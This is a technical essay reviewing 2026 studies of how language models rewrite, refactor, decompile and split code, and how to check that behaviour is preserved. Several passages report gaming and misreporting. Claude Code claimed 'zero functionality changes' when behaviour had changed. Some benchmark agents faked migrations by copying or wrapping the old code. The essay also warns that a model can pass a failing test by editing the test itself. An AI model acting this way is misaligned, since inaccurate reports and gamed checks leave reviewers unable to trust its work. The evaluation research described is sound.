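After LLM4Decompile rewrote Ghidra's output, the share of library functions that compiled rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original fell from 74% to 62%. It fixed 42 functions that Ghidra had got wrong or that didn't compile, but broke 77 that Ghidra had got right. Someone who checked only whether the output compiled would think the tool had improved the code.

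LLM4Decompile dates from 2024 and is built on an old model. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from 2026, altered what the code does less, but its versions still matched the original behavior less often than the Hex-Rays output it started from. The study included none of the leading closed models. The divergence figures are minimums because the generated inputs reached only about 90% of the lines in the library functions and 84% in the vulnerable ones.

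Decompiler output, such as Ghidra's, is harder to rewrite than source code because the model has to infer many of the types, names and called functions that it could read in an agent's Python. The failure rates measured on decompiler output therefore don't apply to ordinary code review, although the same kinds of failure occur there.

### What a tidy copy hides from a reviewer

The vulnerable functions come closest to testing a reading aid, because an analyst opens such a function to find the flaw. Each one came with an input that crashes the original. For 25 of the 287 functions (8.7%), LLM4Decompile's version built and ran but no longer crashed on that input. That is about one in seven of the versions that built. When GLM-5.2 wrote C directly from the machine code, 11 of its 66 working versions no longer crashed.

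A readable rewrite can hide a flaw in the original code by using a wider type or a different constant, or by adding a check that the original lacks. Suppose a function copies a message into a fixed block of memory without checking the message's length. A model trained on thousands of safe versions may add the check. An analyst who reads only the rewrite may then conclude that the program is safe when the original is still open to attack.

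A readable rewrite can also hide what is unknown about the code. The decompilers Ghidra and Hex-Rays might write `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which means "the four bytes stored 40 bytes after `a1`". This is hard to read, but readers can see that they don't know what those bytes are for. To turn it into normal C, the model has to supply a field with a name and a type, and readers can't tell whether these are guesses. LLM4Decompile removed almost all of the placeholders in its input.

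Liu and colleagues found that, among the library functions that built, 53% of those with an added field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. Harder functions may be more prone to both additions and errors, although the gap remained among functions of similar length. In a manual check, 12% of the flagged names referred to nothing in the original. The others renamed or replaced something that was there, often by substituting a standard library call for the project's own version.

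DeGPT made much smaller edits. It removed only 16% of the placeholders, and its versions of library functions diverged from the originals in 5% of cases. Its rewrites preserved every crash. A reviewer looking for a flaw is probably better off with a light edit that leaves the unknowns visible.

Lightly edited code isn't necessarily harder to read. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed tools that recover source code and tested eight methods on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 C functions in 90 ways. It measured readability with a formula that combines 31 features of the code, not with human readers. DeGPT scored well above LLM4Decompile on this formula. Agent4Decompile preserved behaviour best, with correct results on 58% of samples, but its code was barely more readable than the raw decompiler output. FidelityGPT improved readability most and was correct on 35%. The methods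 that rely on general-purpose models all used Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model from 2026.

On a smaller set of 50 functions, Kohli and colleagues changed one step at a time. After one round of feedback from the compiler, about a quarter more of the results were correct, but the gain in readability shrank by 18% because the model added defensive code to get its version to compile. When a model reviewed and revised the code instead, correctness improved by 8.5% and readability by 13.8%. Readability and correctness can therefore improve together, but a high readability score is not evidence that the code still behaves the same way.

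Work on deobfuscation, which means making deliberately scrambled code readable again, supports this. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng and Saha, 2025) trained three models to unscramble C programs. On one type of scrambling, Ministral-8B scored 61 out of 100 for readability and 30 for preserving behaviour, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 57 and 95. The behaviour score is crude because it only compares how many test cases an analysis tool generates for each version. *JSDEOBSBENCH* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) checked behaviour by running the programs. Six models, including GPT-4o, simplified scrambled JavaScript far more than rule-based tools did, but 37.4% of the models' programs failed when run, which rarely happened with the rule-based tools. All of these models are at least a year and a half old.

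### How refactorings of ordinary Java fail

Most reviewers will be reading source code that has its names and types intact. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) studied that case with 10,000 pairs of Java methods and tests from ten open-source projects. Four models refactored the code, and a refactoring counted as correct if it compiled and passed the associated tests. In the median project, GPT-4o succeeded 80.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 77.2%, Qwen2.5-Coder 73.1% and StarCoder2 66.1%. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 all date from 2024. Neither giving the models examples of good refactorings nor limiting the change to a single method made a clear difference.

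The researchers then examined 300 failures by hand:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the surrounding code or invented something | 24.3% |
| It renamed something incorrectly or inconsistently | 15.3% |
| It added new functionality or variables | 13.7% |
| It left the code incomplete | 11.3% |
| It made a syntax or structural error | 9.7% |
| It missed an edge case | 9.0% |
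| It mishandled a type | 8.7% |
| It used a variable outside its scope or caused a conflict | 8.0% |

Many of these are mistakes that a compiler catches immediately, such as a missing bracket or a name changed in one place but not another. A current coding agent would normally see the error message and fix the mistake before a reviewer saw the code.

RefactorAssist, the researchers' repair tool, works in a similar way. It first makes simple repairs without a model, such as restoring deleted imports and closing open brackets. If the tests still fail, it gives the error log and a comparison of the two versions to a second model, which explains what went wrong and suggests a fix. The first model then tries again, up to ten times. On StarCoder2's refactorings, the simple repairs raised the pass rate from 68.4% to 80.3%, and the repeated attempts raised it to 93.4%. Most of the gain came within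 three attempts.

The best configuration used explanations from GPT-4o and repaired 70.8% of the refactorings that were still failing when the loop began, which brought the final pass rate to 94.2%. Without the explanations, the loop repaired only 39.7%. Supplying more code from the rest of the project didn't help.

Those pass rates show that simple repairs and a loop can together fix most of the failures that tests detect. They can't show how many refactorings resemble `decode6`, because a version that passes its tests counts as correct and never enters the loop. Some certainly do, because *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) found changes in behaviour that existing tests had missed. The loop may add a few more, because it stops as soon as the tests pass. A pass after ten rounds of repair is weaker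 evidence about untested inputs than a pass on the first attempt.

### Whether the worst code is the riskiest to rewrite

A team will mostly want rewrites of its worst code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models break such code more often than other code. It used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file has problems such as deep nesting or overlong conditions. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers found that the score agrees well with human judgments of how easy code is to maintain. CodeScene, which sells the metric, employs two of the researchers.

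The researchers took 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines from programming contests, half of them healthy (9 or above) and half unhealthy. They asked six models to refactor the programs "for maintainability and clean code", then ran each program's tests. The models had one attempt and couldn't run anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a sample of 1,000 programs, both directly and through the coding agent Claude Code.

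| Model and release date | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (August 2025) | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4-32B (April 2025) | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 Small (October 2025) | 53.5% | 62.8% |

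The five smaller models clearly broke unhealthy code more often than healthy code. For Sonnet 4.5, with or without Claude Code, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even for the smaller models, the health score poorly predicted which individual rewrites would break. A simple predictor using the score, the file's length and the model's uncertainty did only slightly better than a coin toss. Unhealthy code may also break more often partly because it solves harder problems with more special cases.

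How much the model changes the code seems to matter more. Sonnet 4.5 broke about three times as many programs when asked directly as it did through Claude Code. Claude Code mostly renamed variables and tidied formatting, and it raised the health score in fewer than a quarter of cases. When Sonnet was asked directly, its rewrites both raised the score and passed the tests for 69% of unhealthy programs and 50% of healthy ones. For bad code, an extensive rewrite is therefore more useful than a light edit, but riskier. Claude Code sometimes reported "zero functionality changes" when behaviour had changed, so its reports didn't help identify the failures.

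*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026), a follow-up experiment, tested the effect of pushing an agent to make bolder changes. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B refactored 24,620 contest programs in C++, Java and Python twice each, once without help and once with a tool it could call to list the code's problems and its CodeHealth score. The agent never saw the tests used to check its rewrites. With the tool, it made more structural changes, and the share of rewrites that passed the tests and raised the score went up by 21 to 26 percentage points. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the agent was working towards the same score that the researchers used to judge it.

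On the least healthy code (scores below 4.9 for C++ and 7.1 for Python), the agent succeeded less often with the tool than without it, mainly because more of its rewrites failed the tests. The evidence from very poor code is limited, as only 479 of the 9,825 C++ programs and 10 of the 5,000 Python programs scored below 6.

So for a mid-sized model from 2025, the code that most needs rewriting is also the riskiest to restructure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the earlier results and recommends submitting a refactoring as a separate, documented change. Stronger models may well have narrowed the gap, as the Sonnet results suggest, but neither experiment included a model from 2026.

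A broken rewrite is more likely to go unnoticed in old production code, which is often both hard to read and poorly tested, than in contest programs, which are short and come with thorough tests. For old production code, it makes sense to start with renaming and formatting, and to write tests for the current behaviour before asking a model to restructure it.

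## Checking that the rewrite still does the same thing

The ideal check would take any two programs and always answer correctly whether they are equivalent. No such checker can exist. To see why, suppose someone had one and gave it the plain booking function together with this version of it, where `p` is any program at all:

```python
def merge_bookings_2(bookings):
    run_and_discard_output(p)
    return merge_bookings(bookings)
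```

If `p` eventually stops, the two versions give the same results. If `p` runs forever, the second version never returns anything. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether `p` stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Many pairs of programs are still easy to prove equivalent or inequivalent. When inputs have a fixed size, trying them all is possible in principle, but a function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 10²² years. Practical checks therefore cover only some inputs or only some programs. Some can also be inconclusive, like the tool in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026), which can return "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear". Testing can prove that two programs differ by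 finding one input on which they diverge, but it can't prove them equivalent unless it covers every input.

The easiest check is to ask a model. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026), the model receives only the diff, which lists the lines that changed, and judges whether outputs, errors, timing and other visible effects stay the same. The diff doesn't show whether calls in other files still match, so the prompt has to specify what to assume about renames outside it. The models in the porting experiment often missed changes they had made themselves. A reviewer can't verify a bare verdict, but if the model names an input on which the versions differ, the reviewer can run both versions on it.

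### Tests that already exist

Running the project's test suite on the rewrite takes almost no extra work, but it misses any change that no test exercises.

A port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how much a very good test suite can check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days in May. The test suite is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on which language Bun is written in, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, it contains 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

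The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which now have fixes. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, but release builds omit the Rust counterpart, `debug_assert!`, along with the expression it contains. One of these expressions added a file to the development server's reload list, so reloading broke for some projects in release builds but worked in debug builds.

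Another regression came from a block size that Claude had set to 64 as a placeholder and never replaced. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit that limit, which evidently wasn't covered by any test.

A failing test doesn't always mean that the rewrite is worse. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when reading a file nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The behavior still changed, and someone has to decide whether that matters.

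Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and his count includes only the regressions found so far. Even so, 19 regressions is few for a program this size, but few projects have a test suite nearly as thorough.

### Tests recorded from the original

A team without a good test suite can make one from the original code. The team runs the original on chosen inputs, records the results and requires the rewrite to reproduce them. Nobody has to work out the right answers. The tests will also treat the original's bugs as correct behavior. An equivalence check needs this, but it means a recorded result is not evidence of what anyone intended.

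Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, tried this on a commercial product's web interface, which had about 19,000 lines of code and no consistent tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the tests, and models in the code editor Cursor wrote them. Each test had to pass on the existing code, and the workflow deleted any that still failed after a few repairs. A developer read the failure logs after each round, which is a sensible precaution because a test that fails on the original code may have found a bug.

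The models wrote about 16,000 lines of tests and supporting data in hours. In the modules with the most logic, the tests ran 68% of the lines and 78% of the branches (the alternative paths at each condition).

But a test can run a line without checking what it does. When the models worked without further constraints, nearly 40% of their unit tests raised coverage but were ineffective. The researchers identified these through mutation testing, in which they made small deliberate changes to the code and looked for tests that still passed.

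For example, a test that calls `merge_bookings` with (9, 11) and (10, 12) runs every line, but if it checks only that the result is a list, it will pass even if the times are wrong. Checking that the result is (9, 12) would catch a version that never merges anything, but not one where `<` replaces `<=`. Mutation testing would make that replacement, and the test would still pass, which would show that the suite has no case for back-to-back bookings.

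With the tests in place, a model restructured the code. It could not edit the test files, except in rare cases such as a renamed variable, because a model can otherwise make a failing test pass by changing the test. The share of the code in the routing layer, which determines what appears at each web address, fell from 96% to 29%.

Smolić and colleagues conclude that the tests significantly reduced the risk of breaking something. That is plausible, but more than a fifth of the branches went untested even in the targeted modules. A count of the faults users later ran into would be better evidence than coverage.

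### Differential fuzzing

Recorded tests can reveal a change in behavior only on the inputs they include. Differential fuzzing, the method used in the decompiler study, automatically generates many inputs and compares the outputs of the original and the rewrite. A reviewer can reproduce any mismatch.

Dristi and Dwyer define equivalence under fuzzing for an original *C*, a rewrite *C′* and a set *I* of generated inputs:

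Eq(*C*, *C′*) = 1 if *C*(*i*) = *C′*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*, otherwise 0

They applied this to 364 Python programs from three public benchmarks. Six models rewrote each program twice, once to make it faster and once to simplify it by removing redundancy, for a total of 4,368 rewrites. The prompts included an instruction to return the program unchanged if the model couldn't improve it safely.

The fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each complete program. It also needed rules for which inputs were allowed, because a mismatch on any other input would not show that the rewrite was wrong. GPT-4 had drafted these rules for an earlier study, and people had checked them.

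The researchers discarded 830 rewrites that timed out or didn't compile. Of the 3,538 that remained, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original code. The table gives the percentage of each model's rewrites that behaved differently. The first three columns cover only the simplifications.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | Both kinds of rewrite, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 24 | 36 | 40 | 35 |
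| StarChat2 | 26 | 33 | 46 | 34 |
| CodeLlama | 33 | 24 | 27 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22 |
| Olmo-3 | 19 | 13 | 44 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 16 | 20 | 19 |

Most of the models were worse at safely simplifying the complete programs in APPS than the single functions in HumanEval and MBPP. Overall, simplifying code was about as risky as optimising it for speed, although simplifying usually requires smaller changes.

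All six models are far behind current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. The results for the benchmarks' own tests are more useful. Of the 933 divergent rewrites, 202 (22%) passed every existing test. Having more tests didn't help much. APPS has about 21 per program and MBPP only three, but the tests in both missed roughly the same share of divergent rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests follow similar paths through the code.

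A reviewer is more likely to want the reverse figure, the share of test-passing rewrites that are wrong. If all 2,605 rewrites with no detected divergence passed their tests, that share is about 7%, slightly higher than in the decompiler study.

### What 2,000 agreeing inputs are worth

Suppose the fuzzer finds no divergence. If the two versions really differ on a share *p* of inputs, then the chance that *n* independent random inputs all agree is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

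(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. For 2,000 inputs the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the versions differed on more than 0.15% of inputs, a run of 2,000 would include at least one difference at least 95% of the time.

That bound may not be low enough. If a function runs a million times a day, the rewrite could give a different answer from the original about 1,500 times a day even though the two versions agreed on all 2,000 test inputs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes agreement on three million inputs.

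The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a fuzzer tests the faulty booking function, the one with `<`, on pairs of bookings at random times of day, to the nearest second. The fault shows only if one booking ends exactly when the other starts, which happens in about one pair in 43,000. A run of 2,000 pairs has a 95% chance of missing it. People book rooms on the hour, so they would probably trigger the fault on the first day.

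A fuzzer that steers towards code it hasn't yet run will usually find more faults than one that picks inputs at random. But its inputs are not independent, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. The formula also doesn't account for an attacker, who can deliberately choose a one-in-a-million input that triggers a fault. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that reviews describe passing tests as evidence about the behaviour tested, not as proof of equivalence. Reviews should describe a fuzzing run that finds no faults in the same way, and state how many inputs the fuzzer tried and how it chose them.

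Fuzzing works best on functions that take simple values and return a result. If a function sends email or updates a database, someone has to build a stand-in for the outside system and decide which effects to compare. A script that compares only return values will also miss a change in speed.

### Agents that look for a difference

A fuzzer generates inputs without using information about what the rewrite changed. *DiffTestGen* (2026) gives a model that information, along with the documentation and a map of which functions call which. The model writes tests meant to behave differently before and after the change, and the tool runs each test on both versions. A coding agent can go further by reading all the code, guessing where the versions behave differently and testing the guess.

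Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, used agents in this way to check other agents' work. Each of the benchmark's 20 tasks moves a whole open-source project to a different technology without changing its behaviour, such as translating a C library into Rust or replacing the framework behind a website. These changes are much bigger than a rewrite for readability, but checking them poses the same problem. Eight models were tested in a total of 26 configurations, and each configuration attempted every task once, giving 520 runs.

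| Stage | What a run needs to pass | Runs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Migration Audit | A model reads both versions and finds that the new technology has really replaced the old | 340 |
| Behavioural Tests | The new version gives the recorded result on every fixed check, over 6,000 per task on average | 88 |
| Agentic Verification | Six agents, with an hour each, fail to find any difference in behaviour | 28 |

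The audit exists because an untouched project would pass every behavioural test. The expected results come from running the original code, so that code passes no matter how many tests are added. When an agent fixes a bug, at least one test that failed before now passes, which shows that the agent did something, but a refactoring has no such test.

Thirty runs passed all the behavioural tests but failed the audit. Typical failures included copying the old code into a file with a new extension and writing a thin Rust layer that passed every call to the old C code. On one task, five runs translated the C program into Rust statement by statement, so they gained none of the memory safety that was the reason for switching.

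A rewrite for readability can fail in the same way. If a model writes a function called `merge_bookings` that only calls the hard-to-read `f`, the rewrite will pass every behavioural test but be no easier to understand. Somebody has to check separately that the code became clearer.

The audit relies on a model's judgment, but it takes the majority of three independent answers to each question. Two software engineering researchers also assessed 156 of the runs and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model's judgment was stricter.

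The fixed checks were also hard to pass. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen runs failed a single check. In one project, four different models failed the same check out of 21,769. The original website redirected visitors from `/` to `/#/`, but the new versions didn't, which would have broken every saved link to the site.

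Even among the 88 runs that passed everything, the agents found a difference in 60, or 68%. For each difference, they had to supply a test that passed on the original, failed on the new version and gave the same result three times. The median time to find a difference was 17 minutes.

Most of the differences were ones a test author would be unlikely to think of. ChartMuseum, a server for storing software packages, uses a header to determine how to handle an upload. The original code cut the header off at the first space or semicolon, but the new version cut it off only at a semicolon, so a request with one extra space went to the wrong handler. In another project, the original accepted a comma as the decimal point in a timestamp, while the new version treated the whole timestamp as ordinary text.

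The number of faults found depends heavily on which model does the checking. The two agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 found a difference in 56% and 53% of the 88 runs, while the other four found one in 22% to 26%. Without those two agents, 46 runs would have passed instead of 28. Passing a weak model's check is therefore little evidence that a rewrite still does the same thing as the original. Agents found differences about as often in rewrites by their own family of models (33.9%) as in rewrites by other families (34.3%).

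Claude Opus 5 also did best at the migrations themselves, with five of 20 accepted in its strongest configuration. The stronger models released since August 2026 will probably make fewer mistakes, but they will also be better at finding them, so the share of runs that pass may rise more slowly than the quality of the work.

Sumner used a lighter version of this check on Bun. For each change, at least two separate instances of Claude saw only the diff and were told to assume the code was wrong and find out why. One found that the new code, which had compiled and looked reasonable, freed a block of memory while another library was still using it. This kind of review takes less work than writing a test for every suspicion, but a person or another model then has to judge whether each objection is right.

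### Proof of equivalence

A proof can cover every allowed input at once, as the dense and plain booking functions show. Both sort the bookings and go through them in order, building up a list that starts empty. Suppose the two lists are identical after some number of bookings. If the list isn't empty and the next booking starts no later than the last entry ends, both functions extend that entry to the later of the two end times. Otherwise, both add the booking to the list. The lists therefore remain identical after each booking, however many there are.

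This kind of argument is called induction. It relies on each booking being a tuple of two numbers, and it doesn't cover speed. People make mistakes in such arguments, especially long ones. Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean are programs that check every step.

Britton, Pak and Potanin (2026), in *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust*, built a pipeline that writes and checks equivalence proofs automatically. It handles one kind of refactoring, which moves a block of Rust code into a function of its own. A rule-based tool makes the change, not a language model. The pipeline then works as follows:

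1. It copies the original and the rewrite into two small, separate projects.
2. A tool called Charon translates each version into a simpler language that spells out which part of the program owns each value.
3. A second tool, Aeneas, turns the result into functions that only take values and return values. A function that modified `x` in place becomes one that returns the new `x`.
4. The pipeline generates a Coq file stating that *f*(*x*) = *f′*(*x*) for every allowed input *x*, and Coq checks the proof.

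In one example, the code starts with a variable `x` equal to 0, sets it to 3 and checks that it is 3. A correct rewrite gives the new function access to `x` itself, but a faulty one gives it a copy, so the function changes the copy and `x` stays at 0. Both versions compile. After translation, the correct function returns 3 and the faulty one returns nothing, so Coq accepts the proof only for the correct version.

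The pipeline proved equivalence for 19 of 20 short functions. After a slower first run, ten very simple functions took about two seconds each and the others about four. The researchers then introduced a small fault into each of the 19 successful cases, and the proof failed every time. In the one unsuccessful case, Coq could not prove that a translated loop would finish, although a person could see that it would. A failed proof is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is not evidence that the rewrite behaves differently.

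The 19 out of 20 doesn't apply to Rust in general, because the researchers chose or wrote the functions to suit the tools. The pipeline covers ordinary sequential code with single loops. It does not cover:

- nested loops
- functions passed around as values
- references inside other references in a function's parameters
- data that can change through a shared reference
- code that runs in parallel
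- code marked `unsafe`, which switches off some of the compiler's checks

The refactoring is also easy to prove correct. In the proofs that Britton and colleagues show, Coq replaces each function's name with its definition and checks that the two sides compute to the same thing. That works well when the only change is that some code has moved. A proof for the two booking functions would need the induction above, which a person or a model would have to supply.

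*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) shows this limit with even simpler changes. Mandiga and Li made small mechanical edits to programs in Lean and had an automatic procedure try to prove each edited program equivalent to its original. It succeeded on 408 of 410 edits that added a temporary variable, moved code into a helper function or reversed a condition. It succeeded on only 50 of 122 edits that swapped two operands, such as turning `a + b` into `b + a`, though these swaps were presumably harmless. Nearly all the failures were in recursive functions, which call themselves and often need a proof by induction.

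### Reusing a proof after refactoring

Equivalence proofs were only a preliminary step for Mandiga and Li. Their benchmark, RefactorProof, tests what happens to a proof that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what the program should do) when someone refactors the program without changing its behaviour. The program still meets the specification, but the old proof may no longer pass the proof checker.

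They tested this on the 458 edited programs they had proved equivalent to their originals. The proofs for the original programs came from people or from three small models trained to write proofs. Lean rechecked each one, unchanged, against the edited program. The table shows the percentage of proofs that still passed, averaged over tasks.

| Source of the proofs | Temporary variable added | Code moved to a helper function | Operands swapped or condition reversed | All edits |
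|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 100 | 13 | 72 | 59 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 100 | 26 | 68 | 65 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 100 | 27 | 72 | 65 |

Moving code into a helper function is one of the most common ways to make code readable, and it broke most of the proofs. A typical human-written proof starts by replacing the function's name with its body, and its later steps apply to the code in that body. After the edit, the body contains only a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof no longer applies.

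Broken proofs are usually easy to repair. Mandiga and Li added the helper's name to the step that expands the definition, which fixed 109 of the 139 broken proofs they tried it on. A team that has proved the two versions equivalent may not need this repair, because if both give the same result on every input, anything proved about the original's results also holds for the rewrite's. Mandiga and Li deliberately made the equivalence proofs unavailable because they were measuring whether the old proofs still worked without help.

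RefactorProof is better evidence about which edits break proofs than about whether models or people write proofs that survive edits. Even on the same tasks, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often than the human ones, but people had written theirs to validate a benchmark, not to survive later changes. The comparison also covers only 21 to 25 short programs per model, and the three models could prove only 14% to 16% of the full set of tasks within five attempts.

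A specification also lets people use a rewrite without trusting it. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) presents Prometheus, a system that helps a model prove programs correct in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Prometheus splits a complicated program into smaller functions, proves each one correct and then carries the proof back to the original. It verified 86% of a set of difficult tasks, compared with 68% for a baseline. On the tasks with more complex specifications, it verified 69%, compared with 30% for the baseline.

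Dafny checks the final proof against the original code, so a mistake in the temporary version can waste time but can't get a faulty program approved. However, the proof only shows that the code meets its specification. If the booking function's specification didn't cover back-to-back bookings, it would accept both `<` and `<=`, so a person has to read the specification even when a machine checks the proof.

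## Rewrites whose result can be checked exactly: split changes and formal proofs

Testing leaves some doubt about whether a rewrite still does the same thing, but there is far less doubt with two kinds of rewrite. When a model splits a large change into smaller ones, a program can compare the final files with the ones the agent first delivered. When a model shortens a proof written in the language Lean, the software that verified the old proof can check the new one. A program can catch most of the model's mistakes in both cases, so the main remaining question is whether the result is easier to read.

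### The same files in smaller steps

Agents often deliver tangled changes, which mix edits with different purposes. Suppose an agent delivers one commit with three edits to a booking program:

1. `bookings.py` now calls the merging function `merge_bookings` instead of `f`.
2. `rooms.py` now imports `merge_bookings` instead of `f`.
3. `settings.py` now lets people book 60 days ahead instead of 30.

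Only the third edit should affect users, so a reviewer would want to see it alone. However the commit is split, the final files are the same, and a program can confirm that byte by byte. But the versions in between may not work. The first two edits have to share a commit, because the program fails to start if either is committed without the other. With only the first edit, `rooms.py` refers to a function `f` that no longer exists, and with only the second, it refers to `merge_bookings`, which doesn't exist yet.

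*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* sets out both requirements. Let *V*ᵢ be the project after the first *i* of *k* commits, and let *V*\* be the project after the original patch. Then a good split needs

*V*ₖ = *V*\*, and *R*(*V*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *k*

where *R* is 1 if a version runs and 0 if it doesn't. In the study, a version of a Python project counts as running if the test tool can find and load its tests, even if some of them fail. Broken versions get in the way when developers look for the commit that introduced a fault, because they do this by running the project at different points in its history. The Linux kernel's guidelines require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series.

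### How well agents group the edits

*AtomicCommitBench* (July 2026) tests agents on real changes from ten Python projects. It contains 800 sequences of two to eight consecutive commits. Each sequence is the work of one developer, with at most 48 hours between commits. The agent receives the sequence as one combined diff, together with the project as it stood beforehand but without its history. It has to assign each hunk (an unbroken block of changed lines) to a commit and put the commits in order. The median diff has 12 hunks in six files.

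To compare an agent's grouping with the developer's, the benchmark looks at every pair of hunks. The two groupings agree on a pair if both put the hunks in the same commit or both keep them apart. The score then corrects for luck:

score = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

| Model | Grouping score | Answers that used every hunk exactly once | Test failures confined to one commit |
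|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 798 of 800 | 92% |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 | 712 of 800 | 87% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.31 | 652 of 800 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 550 of 800 | 78% |

Making one commit per changed file scored 0.34, which beat two of the four models. This rule is limited because 59.5% of the developers' commits touched more than one file, and in 35.4% of the changes at least one file had hunks from different commits. The models made similar mistakes, often grouping unrelated edits because they were in the same file or attaching a test to the nearest edit.

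The missing and duplicated hunks are a fairly minor problem, since a program can detect them immediately and have the model try again. The benchmark repaired such answers before scoring them. Almost every sequence of commits then applied without conflicts, but this is weak evidence that the splits are useful, because a single commit containing everything would also apply without conflicts.

A score of 0.46 probably understates how sensible GPT-5.4's commits were. There is often more than one reasonable way to divide a change, and GPT-5.4's and GLM-5's splits matched each other (0.59) more closely than either matched the developers'. The last column of the table doesn't depend on how the developers split the changes. For 151 of the changes, the benchmark undid each commit separately and reran the tests that the change had modified. If each commit holds one complete piece of work, a given test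 should fail only when one particular commit is missing. GPT-5.4's commits and the developers' own both scored 92% on this measure.

### Keeping every step runnable

A sequence of commits can apply without conflicts and still leave the project broken partway through. RucTangle, the method in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, prevents this by running the project after each commit:

1. An agent groups the edits by purpose, puts the commits in order and writes a message for each.
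2. A program applies the commits one at a time and checks that every version can load its tests.
3. If a version fails, the program tries a different order.
4. If that doesn't work, an agent revises the plan, up to twice.
5. If a version still fails, the program merges its commit with the following ones until the result runs.

The last step always succeeds if the finished patch runs, though in the worst case it puts everything back into one commit. That rarely happened with the study's 131 patches, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and which had a median of 350 added lines. RucTangle produced a median of eight commits per patch, and every version ran. With four other methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the histories contained at least one broken version.

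The study also tested whether split histories help other agents repair faulty patches. With RucTangle's commits, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron. Of four other models, two improved, one stayed level and one got slightly worse. But the agents were also told which commit had probably caused the fault, which may account for much of the gain. Commits from two other methods, provided without that information, raised success by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

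Comparing the final files can't catch a commit that reproduces the code exactly but describes it wrongly, as one of these repairs shows. An agent had mistakenly deleted code that added line breaks to the help text in a project called poethepoet. RucTangle put the deletion in a commit and described the line breaks as "redundant" in its message. A repair agent found the deleted code and repeatedly considered restoring it, but it kept going back to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything.

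### Whether reviewers do better with split changes

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 people, of whom 12 were professional developers and the rest were master's or PhD students. They reviewed a change to a Java game of about 3,000 lines. The change combined a refactoring with new behaviour for one of the enemies, and the researchers had planted three defects in it. Half the participants received it as one pull request and half as two.

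| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

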